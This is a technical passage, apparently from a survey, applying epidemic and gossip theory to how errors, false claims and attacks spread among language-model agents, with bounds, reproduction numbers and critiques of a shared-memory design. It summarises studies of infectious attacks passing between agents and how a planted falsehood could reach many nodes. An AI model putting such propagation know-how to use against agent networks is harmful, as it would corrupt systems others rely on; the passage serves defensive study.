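Most of the delay under plain push-pull comes from the last few agents. Chierichetti and colleagues note that, even without the rule against repeated calls, push-pull takes on the order of (log *n*)/(log log *n*) rounds to reach all but a vanishing share of agents. The rule stops agents with only two or three contacts from wasting calls on whichever one they just spoke to. Its theoretical gain is modest at realistic network sizes, since log log *n* is only about 2.6 for a million agents.

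Simulations show a larger effect. In a 51.2-million-member sample of the Twitter network, a message from a random member reached 45.6 million members within eight rounds on average. On a complete graph, the number of informed members can at most triple per round on average, so the message would reach no more than about 6,600 members in eight rounds. Real networks differ from the model, and Doerr and colleagues found a considerable gap between Twitter and a preferential-attachment graph of the same size.

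Among an organisation's agents, the relays would be those that work for several teams, such as a code reviewer with four contacts. An engineer who wants to slow the spread of an error might watch the hubs and overlook the reviewer.

### Messages that need two sources

The theorems so far assume that one contact is enough to spread a message, but some agents might act on a surprising claim only after two others have confirmed it. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) distinguish between hearing something twice and hearing it from two sources. If each exposure works with probability *P*, then at least one of *E* exposures works with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*E*</sup>, even if they all come from the same contact. In threshold contagion, repeats from the same contact have no further effect.

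Suppose 1,000 agents form a ring, each linked to the two nearest agents on each side, and an agent adopts a message once two of its neighbours have. If two adjacent agents adopt first, the next agent on each side is linked to both of them, so it adopts in the next round. The message keeps spreading this way, by two agents per round, and reaches the whole ring after 499 rounds.

A single long link from an adopter to an agent on the far side does not spread the message, because one adopting neighbour is below that agent's threshold. Starting a second wave there takes three long links from adopters. Two go to the same agent, and the third goes to an agent next to it, which has two adopting neighbours once the first agent adopts. Centola and Macy call the number of links in such a connection the width of the bridge.

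Moving an existing link can block the spread. If the link between agents 100 and 102 moves elsewhere, a wave arriving at agent 101 stops there, because agents 102 and 103 each have only one adopting neighbour, 101. The wave coming round the other way still reaches them, but if a link is also missing on that side, the agents between the two gaps will almost certainly never adopt. In Centola and Macy's simulations, higher thresholds meant that it took more random links to speed up the spread and fewer to stop it. In simple contagion, by contrast, a few long links always help.

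Later work showed that long links also speed up threshold contagion under certain conditions. Ghasemiesfeh, Ebrahimi and Gao (2013) studied a ring that keeps its short links and gains random long ones. They proved that the spreading time lies between the orders √(*n*/log *n*) and (*n*⁴ log *n*)<sup>1/5</sup>. For a million agents, ignoring constants, that is between about 270 and 107,000 rounds, compared with 500,000 on the plain ring. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) narrowed this range to order *n*<sup>2/3</sup>, or 10,000 rounds for a million agents, up to slowly growing factors.

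The exponent comes from the three long links needed to start a new stretch of adopters. A stretch of *L* adopters has a number of long links proportional to *L*, so the probability that one of them reaches a given agent elsewhere is of order *L*/*n*. The probability that two links reach that agent and a third reaches its neighbour is of order (*L*/*n*)³. With *n* possible places, the expected number of new starts is of order *L*³/*n*², which reaches 1 when *L* is about *n*<sup>2/3</sup>. Growing the first stretch to that length takes most of the time, because each new stretch then sends out long links of its own.

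All of this keeps the short links in place. Eckles and colleagues then replaced the links to second-nearest neighbours with random ones, so that strict threshold contagion could not spread at all. They also loosened the threshold: an agent with just one adopting neighbour adopts with a small probability *q* in each round. One adopter on the far side can now start a wave by itself, so two long links to the same agent are enough. The expected number of such agents is of order *L*²/*n*, and a stretch of about √*n* adopters will do. It grows at rate *q*, and the time is of order

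$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{q}$$

up to a factor of (log log *n*)². The original ring, with all its short links, takes at least *n*/4 rounds whatever *q* is. In large networks the rewired graph is therefore faster whenever *q* is much larger than 1/√*n*, which is one in a thousand for a million agents. When adoption takes θ adopting neighbours, the required *q* rises to order *n*<sup>−1/θ</sup>, or about one in a hundred for a threshold of three.

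These results describe growth rates, and the proved bound is weak at realistic sizes. With its constants included, it beats *n*/4 for a million agents only if *q* is above about 0.11. Simulations are more favourable to long links. With 1,000 agents, Eckles and colleagues found that the rewired graph was faster at *q* above 0.0074. They also simulated spread on real social networks from villages in China, Uganda and India and from American colleges, with a threshold of two and *q* = 0.05. Rewiring 10% of the links at random shortened the average time to reach 90% of people in every set of networks. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more links at random sped up the spread more than adding 25% that closed triangles.

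Long links can still slow the spread when there are few of them. If single-contact adoption happens only along the short links, moving fewer than about √*n* links has this effect, because each move leaves a gap in the short links and the long links rarely meet. The slowdown did not appear in simulations where any link could cause single-contact adoption.

The results also require that agents rarely drop the message after adopting it. In the theorem that allows agents to drop it, the chance per round must be well below 1/√*n*. Centola and Macy had tried thresholds with some randomness, but their agents reconsidered in every round, so an agent that had adopted the message because of a single neighbour soon dropped it. This difference in whether adopters reconsider explains much of the disagreement.

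Language-model agents may or may not reconsider what they have accepted. An agent that has merged faulty code rarely looks at it again, while one that rereads the evidence each round might drop a poorly supported claim. A designer can instruct agents to act only on two sources, but the theorems suggest that this rule would slow an error much less in a large network if agents broke it even occasionally. Vaid's test had no strict threshold, since one accepted cheat was often enough.

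### Two propositions about an agent memory system

Designers of agent systems have begun to cite this theory. Halaharvi (2026), in *HyphaeDB*, describes a shared memory that sends news to agents without waiting for them to search. Agents and pieces of knowledge are nodes in a 1,536-dimensional space, where nodes on similar topics are close together. An agent's position changes to reflect its recent work. When something changes, the system notifies the ten nearest nodes by default, except any that score too low on relevance, and repeats the step from each recipient. The paper states two propositions about this process and sketches their proofs, but neither proposition holds as stated.

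According to the proposition about speed, a notice with enough energy (a budget explained below) reaches every node in its "topological neighborhood" in order log *N* rounds, where *N* is the number of nodes. The proof sketch relies on the system's index, HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), a layered graph that many databases use to find similar items. Such graphs have short paths, and Halaharvi cites an epidemic result from 2000 as proof that information crosses them in order log *N* rounds if each node tells at least two others.

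The cited paper, Moore and Newman's *Epidemics and percolation in small-world networks*, has no theorem about log *N* rounds or about telling two others. It calculates how many people must be susceptible, or how easily a disease must pass between them, before an outbreak becomes an epidemic. On a ring with five neighbours on either side and shortcuts equal to 1% of its links, the critical share of susceptible people is 40.1%. The paper covers spreading time in one sentence, which equates it with the path length inside connected clusters and refers to earlier work. If anything, the threshold suggests the opposite of the cited result, since an outbreak can die out on a small-world graph despite its short paths.

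HyphaeDB sends the notice only to the nearest nodes, which Halaharvi calls the critical difference from standard gossip. A simpler argument for log *N* therefore does not apply. It assumes that every node forwards the notice along all its links, so that the time equals the distance, which is short in such graphs. The usual theorems depend on random choice, because it gives every link a chance to carry the message, including the few long ones. Habiba and Khan, whose proposal for gossip among agents HyphaeDB builds on, also state their guarantee for random peers.

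In the ring of 10,000 agents with 500 shortcuts, if each agent sends only to its ten nearest neighbours, the shortcuts go unused and the farthest agent is again 1,000 rounds away. The problem is worse in clusters. If an agent's ten nearest nodes all work on its own topic, and the same is true for each of those nodes, the notice never leaves the topic, however much energy it has. Nearby senders also choose largely the same recipients, so many copies are wasted.

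HyphaeDB has two features that might restore the speed, but the sketch analyses neither. Periodic sweeps compare neighbouring nodes and forward whatever is missing. The system also promotes a notice to a higher layer with longer links once at least five nodes on one topic have received it and no contradiction has been flagged. Halaharvi describes promotion as emergent consensus, but the rule counts the nodes that have received a notice, so a false claim that five nodes receive and ignore would qualify.

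The other proposition limits how many nodes a notice can reach. Each notice starts with some energy, and each hop uses an amount equal to the inverse of the link's weight, so hops over strong links use less. The proposition is that a notice with starting energy *E*₀, on a graph with average weight *w*, reaches at most *E*₀*w* nodes. According to the sketch, the energy is enough for at most *E*₀*w* hops, and each hop visits one new node.

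That would be true if the notice travelled as a single token. In the published algorithm, each node makes a separate copy for every recipient, and each copy keeps all the remaining energy, minus the cost of its own hop. Energy therefore limits how many hops a notice can travel, and the number of copies multiplies at each one. Take a notice with energy 3.5 on links of weight 1, where each hop costs 1. The proposition allows it to reach three nodes. The algorithm delivers it three hops out, and if every node forwards to ten new ones, it reaches

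$$10+10^2+10^3=1{,}110$$

nodes. Overlap between recipients lowers the number, but even on a ring lattice with ten neighbours each, where overlap is severe, three hops reach 30 nodes. The average weight is a further mistake, because a notice can follow a path of links that are stronger and cheaper than average and so travel more hops than the formula allows.

The default settings make the gap larger. With a fan-out of ten and each hop using 1 unit of energy, a notice about a passing task starts with about 3 units and can travel two hops, reaching up to 110 nodes. A plain fact starts with about 9 units, enough to reach every node in any existing system unless overlap, low relevance or a separate cap on hops stops it first. Splitting the remaining energy among the copies would make a bound of this kind true, because every delivery would use energy from one fixed supply, but notices would not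 travel nearly as far. Halaharvi says the system's behaviour still needs testing in practice, but also relies on the energy model to limit the damage from any single agent's output. An operator who trusted the bound might expect a planted falsehood to reach three nodes when it could reach more than a thousand.

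## Proved limits on how far a message spreads

Under the push protocol, a message eventually reaches everyone because adopters never stop calling other agents. It can fall short only if agents ignore messages they receive or drop them later. Theorists have proved how often this must happen for a message's reach to stay small.

### The reproduction number

The simplest model leaves out the graph. In a branching process, each adopter causes a random number of new adopters, independently of the others, and the average of that number is the reproduction number *R*. The seed, which is the agent where the message starts, causes *R* adoptions on average. Those adopters cause *R*² between them, the next generation *R*³, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the average reach is

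$$1+R+R^2+R^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

This is 2 agents for *R* = 0.5, 10 for *R* = 0.9 and 100 for *R* = 0.99. Small reductions in *R* therefore matter most when *R* is just below 1. Lowering *R* from 0.99 to 0.9 removes nine tenths of the reach, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 removes only a sixth.

The number of agents reached varies widely around its average. Suppose the number of new adopters per adopter follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice when each adopter has many contacts and each contact has a small chance of adopting. At *R* = 0.9, the message never spreads beyond the seed in 41% of runs and reaches at most two agents in more than half. The mean is 10 agents, with a standard deviation of 30.

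When *R* is above 1, the message can keep spreading until it runs out of new agents, though it may still die out early. At *R* = 1.5, it dies out early in 42% of runs if the number of adoptions each adopter causes follows a Poisson distribution. This rises to 67% with the more uneven geometric distribution, because more adopters cause no adoptions. Some agents can spread a message much more than others. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which studied attacks that pass between language-model agents, the three largest spreaders passed the attack directly to 19, 16 and 12 others. *R* also fell below 1 in that study as untouched agents ran out, so the total number of agents reached grew roughly linearly instead of exponentially.

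An *R* measured in one system may not apply to another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends estimating *R* separately for each deployment, because repeated contacts, shared causes of failure and rules that block certain actions can shift the threshold.

On a graph where every agent has *d* links and each link transmits with probability *p*, the seed converts *dp* neighbours on average. Each later adopter has at most *d* − 1 neighbours left to convert, since it got the message from one of its *d* neighbours. The average reach is therefore at most 1 + *dp*/(1 − (*d* − 1)*p*), provided (*d* − 1)*p* is below 1. With ten links per agent and an 8% transmission probability, the bound is 3.9 agents, however large the network.

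### Graphs with hubs

That calculation fails when degrees vary. A message is more likely to reach a well-connected agent, which then sends it to many others, so the average degree understates the spread. Using the spectral radius instead of the average degree corrects for this.

A graph's adjacency matrix *A* has a 1 for each pair of linked agents and a 0 for every other pair. The entries of *A*<sup>*k*</sup> count the routes of *k* hops between two agents, and the spectral radius ρ(*A*) is the factor by which the number of routes grows per hop in the long run. If every agent has degree *d*, ρ(*A*) equals *d*. In a star of 1,000 agents, there are 999 ways to go from the centre to an outer agent and back, so the number of routes grows by a factor of 999 every two hops, or an average of √999 (about 32) per hop, although the average degree is only about 2. In the six-agent contract example,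 ρ(*A*) is about 2.28, between the average degree of 2 and the highest degree of 3.

A message that has to cross *k* different links gets through with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. The expected number of adopters is therefore at most the sum, over all lengths *k*, of the number of routes of length *k* times *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. This sum is finite if *p*ρ(*A*) is below 1, so *p*ρ(*A*) takes the place of *R*.

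Lemonnier, Scaman and Vayatis (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Influence in Diffusion Networks and Application to Bond Percolation*, turned this idea into bounds for the independent cascade on any graph. They replace each link's probability *p* with its hazard, −ln(1 − *p*), which is slightly larger. Hazards are convenient because they add up: if several contacts succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all fail is *e* to the power of minus their total hazard. The hazards form a matrix *H*, and ρ is the spectral radius of (*H* + *H*<sup>T</sup>)/2, the average of *H* and its mirror image. If ρ is below 1 and the message starts from *n*₀ of the *n* agents, the average reach σ satisfies

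$$\sigma_{\text{any seeds}}\le n_0+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}\,\sqrt{n_0(n-n_0)},\qquad \sigma_{\text{random seeds}}\le\frac{n_0}{1-\rho}$$

The first bound holds even if an attacker picks the seeds, and it grows with the square root of the network's size. The second bound holds if the seeds are chosen at random, and it does not depend on the network's size. For one seed, the second bound is the branching formula with ρ in place of *R*.

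One example is a random regular graph of 10,000 agents with degree 10 and a transmission probability of 8%. Each link has a hazard of 0.0834, so ρ is 0.834. On average, the message reaches at most 6 agents from a random seed and at most 225 from any seed. The table compares this graph with a star whose links transmit only 0.8% of the time.

| 10,000 agents, one seed | ρ | Worst seed: bound | Worst seed: actual | Random seed: bound | Random seed: actual |
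|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random regular, 8% per link | 0.83 | 225 | about 3.9 | 6.0 | about 3.9 |
| Star, 0.8% per link | 0.80 | 83 | 81 | 5.1 | 1.7 |

The first bound has to be so high because it must also hold for the star. A message that starts at the star's centre has 9,999 chances to spread, and the bound is only two agents above the true average. (For a chosen seed, links leading back into it can be left out under the theorem, which halves ρ for the centre of a star.) The random regular graph has no agent like the star's centre, so the same bound is almost 60 times too high there. An operator who knows only ρ can't tell which case applies.

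These bounds apply to averages, but they also limit how often a message can spread far. If the average reach is at most 6, then at most about one run in a hundred can reach 600 agents, because more such runs would push the average above 6. A stronger result holds for two-way links. Even if an attacker could see which links were going to transmit before choosing the seed, the average reach would be at most √(*n*/(1 − ρ)), or 245 agents in the regular graph.

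Above the threshold, the bounds are proportional to the size of the network. Raising the transmission probability in the regular graph from 8% to 15% increases ρ to 1.63 and the bound to about 6,550 agents. The message actually reaches about 3,050 agents on average, because it dies out early in 45% of runs and reaches about 55% of the agents in the rest.

Suppose an agent has two neighbours, B and C. If B has not passed on the message, the message has probably not travelled far, so C is less likely to have passed it on either. The chance that both fail is therefore at least the product of their separate chances of failing. The proof relies on this inequality. The mean-field approximation treats neighbours' states as independent and uses exactly that product, so it gives an upper bound on the spread as long as the links transmit independently.

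*Spectral Bounds in Random Graphs Applied to Spreading Phenomena and Percolation* (Lemonnier, Scaman and Vayatis, 2016) relaxes that condition slightly by allowing correlation between links at a local scale. In a network of *n* agents, reach is still at most of order √*n* below the threshold and of order *n*<sup>2/3</sup> at the threshold. For 10,000 agents, ignoring constants, these bounds are 100 and about 460 agents.

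The theorem averages *H* with its mirror image to account for one-way links. If each of six agents in a chain passes on an error 90% of the time, the error reaches 4.7 of them on average. But the spectral radius of *H* alone is 0, because no route in a chain returns to where it started and so routes cannot exceed a certain length. An engineer who relied on that radius would wrongly conclude that nothing could spread through the pipeline. Including the mirror image raises the radius to about 2.1, so the theorem gives no false assurance.

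### Messages that agents can drop

In the independent cascade, an agent that adopts a message gets one chance to pass it to each neighbour and never drops it. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analyses a process in which agents can drop a message and later adopt it again. In each round, the *N* agents split at random into pairs, with one asking and the other answering. An asker that has adopted the message passes it to its partner with probability β, but an answerer never passes it to the asker. Each adopter drops the message with probability γ per round.

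Let *c* be the share of adopters. There are *N*/2 conversations per round, and in a share *c*(1 − *c*) of them an adopter asks and a non-adopter answers. The next round's share is therefore

$$c_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,c_t+\frac{\beta\,c_t(1-c_t)}{2}$$

When adopters are rare, each one adds β/2 new adopters per round and loses the message at rate γ, so the share of adopters grows only if β > 2γ. An adopter keeps the message for 1/γ rounds on average, so its reproduction number is β/(2γ), which must again exceed 1 for the message to spread. Growth stops when the share reaches 1 − 2γ/β, where gains equal losses. If β is at most 2γ, the share falls to zero from any starting point.

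Gu and colleagues replace the round-by-round equation with a continuous one, which they can solve exactly. Starting from one adopter, the number of rounds until a share *c* has the message is

$$T=\frac{2}{\beta-2\gamma}\left[\ln N+\ln\frac{c\,(\beta-2\gamma)}{\beta-2\gamma-\beta c}\right]$$

The time grows with ln *N*, as it does in the push protocol. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, the message settles at 75% of agents, and in a network of a million agents it takes 47 rounds to reach half a million.

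The continuous version slightly underestimates the number of rounds. Repeating the round-by-round equation with the same values gives about 53. In the paper's example, with β = 1 and no recovery, a billion agents take only about 14 more rounds than a million. But the number of adopters grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per round in that case, so a thousandfold increase takes at least 17 rounds.

Both versions also describe only the average course of a large outbreak, so they leave out the chance that a message dies out early. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, a message that starts from a single agent dies out in one run out of six. The largest simulation in the paper did not test this, because it began with 1,024 adopters among a million agents to save computing. In that simulation, almost all the agents had adopted the message before round 32.

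Random pairing is a strong assumption, because most agents talk repeatedly to the same few partners, and it doesn't necessarily err on the side of caution. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that agree on a word. For most of the models tested, it took fewer stubborn agents to overturn the agreed word on a fixed network than under random pairing.

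On a fixed graph, the corresponding condition for early growth is βρ(*A*) > δ, where β is the transmission probability per link and δ is the chance per round that an adopter drops the message. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derived this condition for false claims in agent teams and fitted the model to the spread they observed in four kinds of team. The fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025 per round, while β was at least 0.37. Because agents almost never dropped a claim, the condition held easily on any graph with a loop, and the threshold gave little protection. By the end, between 82% and 100% of agents had adopted the claim.

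### A model with rejection and correction

Agents can also reject a claim before adopting it, or check facts before they ever hear it. Niu, Shu and Zhao's model includes both. It follows one false claim, and each agent moves between the four states described earlier at these rates:

| From | To | What happens | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the claim | Received | An adopter *j* sends it to agent *i* | *T*<sub>*ij*</sub> |
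| Received | Adopted | The agent repeats or uses it | σ |
| Received | Rejected | The agent checks it first | ν |
| Adopted | Rejected | The agent learns of its mistake | γ |
| Lacks the claim | Rejected | The agent checks the facts in advance | η |
| Rejected | Lacks the claim | The agent loses the correction | ω |

The last row matters for language model agents because they can lose a correction when their context is cleared and then accept the same false claim again.

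To find out whether a new claim will grow, Niu and colleagues calculate a next-generation matrix *K*. Its entry for agents *i* and *j* is the number of times *j* can be expected to make *i* adopt the claim during one spell as an adopter, while the claim is still rare:

$$K_{ij}=\frac{\omega_i}{\eta_i+\omega_i}\times\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_i+\nu_i}\times\frac{T_{ij}}{\gamma_j}$$

The first factor is the chance that *i* has no correction in place when the claim arrives. The second is the chance that *i* adopts a claim it has received. The third is the number of times *j* sends the claim to *i* before someone corrects *j*. If these are 3/4, 1/2 and 0.12, then the entry in *K* for each link is 0.045.

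Their first theorem states that a small amount of the claim dies out if the spectral radius of *K*, written *R*<sub>err</sub>, is below 1, and grows if it is above 1. With the values above, *R*<sub>err</sub> is 16 × 0.045 = 0.72 on a graph where every agent has 16 links.

The factors multiply, so halving any one of them halves *R*<sub>err</sub>. An engineer can therefore choose whichever is easiest to reduce, by adding checks before adoption, correcting errors faster afterwards, or making corrections last longer. If corrections never disappeared and every agent checked even a little in advance, the first factor would be zero and no false claim could take hold in the long run. The theorem is exact for the mean-field equations, but in a real network of limited size a claim can still die out by chance when *R*<sub>err</sub> is above 1.

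### Can a graph be both accurate and safe?

Agents pass on fewer errors when they have fewer links, but they also need links to check their answers. The second theorem is about this tradeoff.

Niu and colleagues model accuracy as a simple vote. Each agent has one signal of its own and one from each of its *d* neighbours. Every signal is correct with the same probability, independently of the rest, and the agent goes with the majority, tossing a coin if there is a tie. The minimum degree *k*<sub>∗</sub> is the smallest number of neighbours an agent needs to reach a target accuracy. Independence is the weakest assumption, because copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes.

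For safety, suppose that all agents adopt at the same rate. Let *q* be the product of the first two factors in *K*, which is the chance that an exposure leads to adoption, and let τ be the number of exposures per link. Then *R*<sub>err</sub> = *q*τρ(*A*). The spectral radius of a graph with two-way links is never below its average degree, and the average degree is never below the minimum. If every agent has at least *k*<sub>∗</sub> neighbours, it follows that

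$$R_{\text{err}}\ \ge\ q\,\tau\,k_*$$

If *q*τ*k*<sub>∗</sub> is 1 or more, no graph both meets the accuracy target and keeps errors from growing. If *q*τ*k*<sub>∗</sub> is below 1, a connected graph in which every agent has exactly *k*<sub>∗</sub> links does both, provided such a graph exists for that number of agents. No other graph that meets the accuracy target has a lower *R*<sub>err</sub>.

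The example has 32 agents, signals that are correct 65% of the time and a target accuracy of 90%. An agent with 14 neighbours has 15 signals, including its own, and is right 88.7% of the time. A fifteenth neighbour doesn't improve accuracy, because it only makes a tie possible. With 16 neighbours accuracy is just over 90%, so *k*<sub>∗</sub> is 16. Each link carries 0.12 exposures.

| Chance of adopting (*q*) | *R*<sub>err</sub> at degree 16 | *R*<sub>err</sub> at degree 31 (complete) | Degrees that are accurate and safe |
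|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | none |

If agents are cautious, any graph is safe and only accuracy limits the choice. If they are moderately credulous, only a middle range of graphs works. If they are very credulous (*q* above 0.52), none does, because even 16 links per agent are too many.

Changing the graph can't help in the last case, but better agents can. If signals were correct 80% of the time, four neighbours would be enough for 94% accuracy, and at *q* = 2/3, *R*<sub>err</sub> would fall from 1.28 to 0.32. Accuracy and safety conflict mainly when agents are individually weak and need to consult many neighbours.

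The impossibility result also depends on requiring *every* agent to be accurate. If only the lead's answer matters, the 32 agents can be arranged in a star with the lead at the center. The lead then has 32 signals and is right about 96% of the time. The star's spectral radius is √31 ≈ 5.6, so *R*<sub>err</sub> is only 0.45 even at *q* = 2/3. The workers have two signals each and are still right 65% of the time, which may not matter if they never act on their own.

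### The message budget

All of this assumes that a new link adds new exposures, which is true if an adopter sends the full claim to every neighbour. But an agent might have time for only a fixed number of messages, as in the push protocol. A new link then spreads the same number of messages across more neighbours.

The third theorem covers this case. Let each adopter have a total of *b* exposures to divide equally among the agents it can send to. An adopter with 10 recipients gives each of them *b*/10, and one with 30 gives each *b*/30. Either way the shares add up to *b*. In matrix terms, every column of *K* adds up to *qb*, and a matrix without negative entries whose columns all have the same sum has that sum as its spectral radius. Therefore

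$$R_{\text{err}}=q\,b$$

on every graph in which each agent has someone to send to, including graphs with hubs and one-way links. Density has no effect on the threshold. With *b* = 1.8, for example, *R*<sub>err</sub> is 0.6 at *q* = 1/3 and 1.2 at *q* = 2/3, whether agents have 8 neighbours or 30.

The same algebra would apply if each agent had a fixed amount of attention and divided it among its incoming messages. The rows of the matrix would then have equal sums instead of the columns, and the limit would again not depend on the network's density.

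Whether a denser network is riskier therefore depends on how its agents send messages, which a diagram of the links doesn't show. Posting to a shared board or copying in the whole team is close to a fixed exposure per link, since reaching one more reader takes the sender no extra work. An agent that has to write to each colleague separately under a token limit is closer to a fixed budget. If a study compares sparse and dense teams without reporting how many messages each agent sent, readers can't separate the effect of the graph from the effect of message volume.

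However, dense graphs still have a drawback under a fixed budget, because the budget reduces the spread of correct signals as well as false claims. The voting model assumes that each neighbour's signal arrives in full, but an agent with 30 neighbours and time to write to only two of them would not give the other 28 the second opinion that the accuracy calculation requires.

### Thresholds and actual cascades

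Niu and colleagues also simulated the full random process on ring-like graphs of 32 agents. They ran 500 simulations for each of the 42 combinations of seven degrees from 8 to 30, the three values of *q*, and the two kinds of budget. They counted a run as a cascade if at least seven agents adopted the claim.

The table shows four of the combinations with a fixed exposure per link. For comparison, the fourth column gives the chance that a branching process with the same rates grows from one adopter to at least seven.

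| *q* | Degree | *R*<sub>err</sub> | Branching process | Simulated cascades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 9% | 4.6% |
| 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 30% | 19.6% |
| 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 33% | 26.6% |
| 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 59% | 58.4% |

The chance of a cascade changes gradually around *R*<sub>err</sub> = 1. Just above it, most claims still die out early, and well below it, about one claim in 22 still becomes a cascade. The branching process closely approximates the spread of the most contagious claim but overestimates the spread of the others, probably because it has an unlimited supply of agents. In a network of 32, an agent that rejects the claim is temporarily unreachable, and at *q* = 1/3 agents reject the claim twice as often as they adopt it.

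Graphs with the same *R*<sub>err</sub> can also behave differently. With a fixed budget per sender and *q* = 2/3, *R*<sub>err</sub> was 1.2 at every degree, but the share of runs with a cascade ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%. This does not contradict the third theorem, which covers only the start of the spread, when nearly every contact is new. Later, on a sparse ring, adopters use much of their budget on neighbours that others have already reached. For a team of a few dozen agents, *R*<sub>err</sub> is useful for comparing designs, but an operator who wants to know the chance of a large cascade has to simulate the spread.

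### Two other spectral models

Other papers on language-model agents also use a spectral radius, but their values don't mark a threshold in the same way. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) studied three copies of DeepSeek-chat that judged one another's answers, and measured how far each judge shifted the others' choice of reasoning strategy, such as working step by step. These shifts, between 0.14 and 0.30, are the off-diagonal entries of a three-by-three matrix. The diagonal entries, which represent each agent's influence on itself, are 1. The matrix's spectral radius was 1.39, and Liu classifies any value substantially above 1 as a cascade.

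With ones on the diagonal, any influence that can travel in a loop pushes the radius above 1, as Liu acknowledges, so only the excess over 1 is informative. Without the diagonal, the radius is 0.39, which in an ordinary epidemic model would mean that the preference dies out. Even 0.39 may be too high, because replacing the judges with coin flips still gave a radius of about 1.19 with the diagonal included. Roughly half of the excess could therefore be random drift in how agents update their strategies. When Liu let all three agents judge one another, the diversity of their strategies, measured as entropy, fell by less than 2%.

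Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, uses a linear model in which each agent's share of false claims depends on everyone's share in the previous round:

$$H^{(t+1)}=P\,H^{(t)}+\varepsilon^{(t)}$$

The matrix *P* holds each agent's influence on every other agent, and ε stands for new errors. Without new errors, false claims eventually fade if the spectral radius of *P* is below 1. The reproduction number that Jamshidi reports is instead the average of *P*'s row sums. The two agree when all agents are alike but can differ widely when the network has hubs. In a star of 32 agents with an influence of 0.2 on each link, the average row sum is 0.39 and the spectral radius is 1.11, so errors would grow even though the average is below 1.

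Jamshidi tested six agents over five rounds, with some of them under attack. The reproduction number was 0.86 on a ring, 1.13 on a complete graph and 1.21 on a graph with hubs. False claims increased on all three, by 18%, 37% and 45%. New errors can explain why they increased on the ring even though its reproduction number was below 1. If a system keeps 86% of its false claims each round and adds the same number of new ones each time, it has almost four times as many in the fifth round as in the first, and it levels off at about seven times as many. A spectral radius below 1 guarantees that any single error eventually fades, but the total fades only if agents also stop making new ones.

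## How dependence between agents changes the limits

Bounds on reach depend on a multiplication that is valid only if contacts are independent. Take a route of three links, from A through B and C to D. For any agents at all, the chance that a message crosses every link is

$$P(1,2,3)=P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)$$

where the bar means "given that the message crossed". If the links transmit independently, success on the first link has no effect on the second. Each factor is then the ordinary transmission probability *p*, and the product is *p*³. At *p* = 10%, that is one chance in 1,000. But if B, C and D are copies of one model that always decide alike, the last two factors are 1 and the chance is one in ten.

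The other main step, adding up the chances of all the routes to an agent, is valid without that assumption, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even when the events depend on each other.

Dependence can make a calculated reach too high or too low. The direction depends on what the agents have in common.

### Neighbours that adopt together

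An adopter usually has at least one neighbour that has also adopted, the one that persuaded it. Neighbours' states therefore become correlated as a message spreads, even if each contact succeeds or fails independently. The mean-field approximation ignores this correlation.

Suppose agents can drop a message and adopt it again, and let *x*<sub>*i*</sub> be the chance that agent *i* has currently adopted it. Agent *j* can convert *i* only while *j* has adopted the message and *i* has not. The chance of that is

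$$P(j\text{ has adopted, } i\text{ has not})=x_j(1-x_i)-\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}$$

The covariance in the last term is the chance that both agents have adopted minus *x*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*j*</sub>. The mean-field approximation leaves it out. If half the agents have adopted the message and neighbours are in the same state 70% of the time, the chance that a given agent has not adopted but its neighbour has is 15%, while the approximation puts it at 25%. As long as the covariance is never negative, the approximation overestimates new adoptions. The extra adopters it predicts then persuade still more agents, so its estimate of how many have adopted stays above the true number.

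In 2014 Eric Cator and Piet Van Mieghem proved that the covariance between two agents' states is never negative. Their proof treats all the random events as decided in advance. One more successful contact, or one fewer moment at which an agent drops the message, can then add later adopters but never remove any. The agents' states therefore all increase with the same independent inputs, and by the FKG inequality such quantities can't be negatively correlated.

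*Nodal infection …* claimed that its proof also covered agents that drop a message for good. Rodriguez, Roldán-Correa and Valencia (2018), in *Comment on "Nodal infection …"*, showed that it does not. An extra contact can remove an adopter as well as add one, because an agent reached earlier may already have dropped the message by the time it would otherwise have been spreading it. They also gave a two-agent example in which the covariance is negative.

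*Reply to "Comment on 'Nodal infection …'"* (Cator, Donnelly and Van Mieghem, 2018) concedes the first point and disputes the second. The example codes the states as 0 (never adopted), 1 (spreading) and 2 (finished), and the sign of the covariance changes if the last code is −1 instead. A more natural question is whether each agent is spreading the message at a given moment. In the two-agent example, the probability that both are spreading it after one unit of time is 17%, compared with 12% if their states were independent. Peter Donnelly had already proved in 1993, by another method, that this correlation is positive in both models. Cator and colleagues conclude that the mean-field figure never underestimates the spread among agents that can readopt.

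Threshold contagion is an exception, because adjacent adopters convert more agents than scattered ones. On the earlier ring of 1,000 agents with a threshold of two, two adjacent adopters convert two more agents in the first round. A mean-field calculation, which treats the same two adopters as spread evenly over the ring, predicts only 0.02 new adopters.

### Agents that persuade everyone or no one

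Agents differ in how often and how convincingly they write. Both traits affect all of an agent's messages, so its links tend to succeed or fail together.

Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, give an example of how dependence between links affects spread. Each agent has two contacts. In the extreme case, half the agents persuade everyone they contact and the other half persuade no one, so each link transmits with probability 1/2. A message then fails to leave its source half the time, whenever the source is one of the unpersuasive agents. If the links were independent, it would fail only a quarter of the time (1/2 × 1/2).

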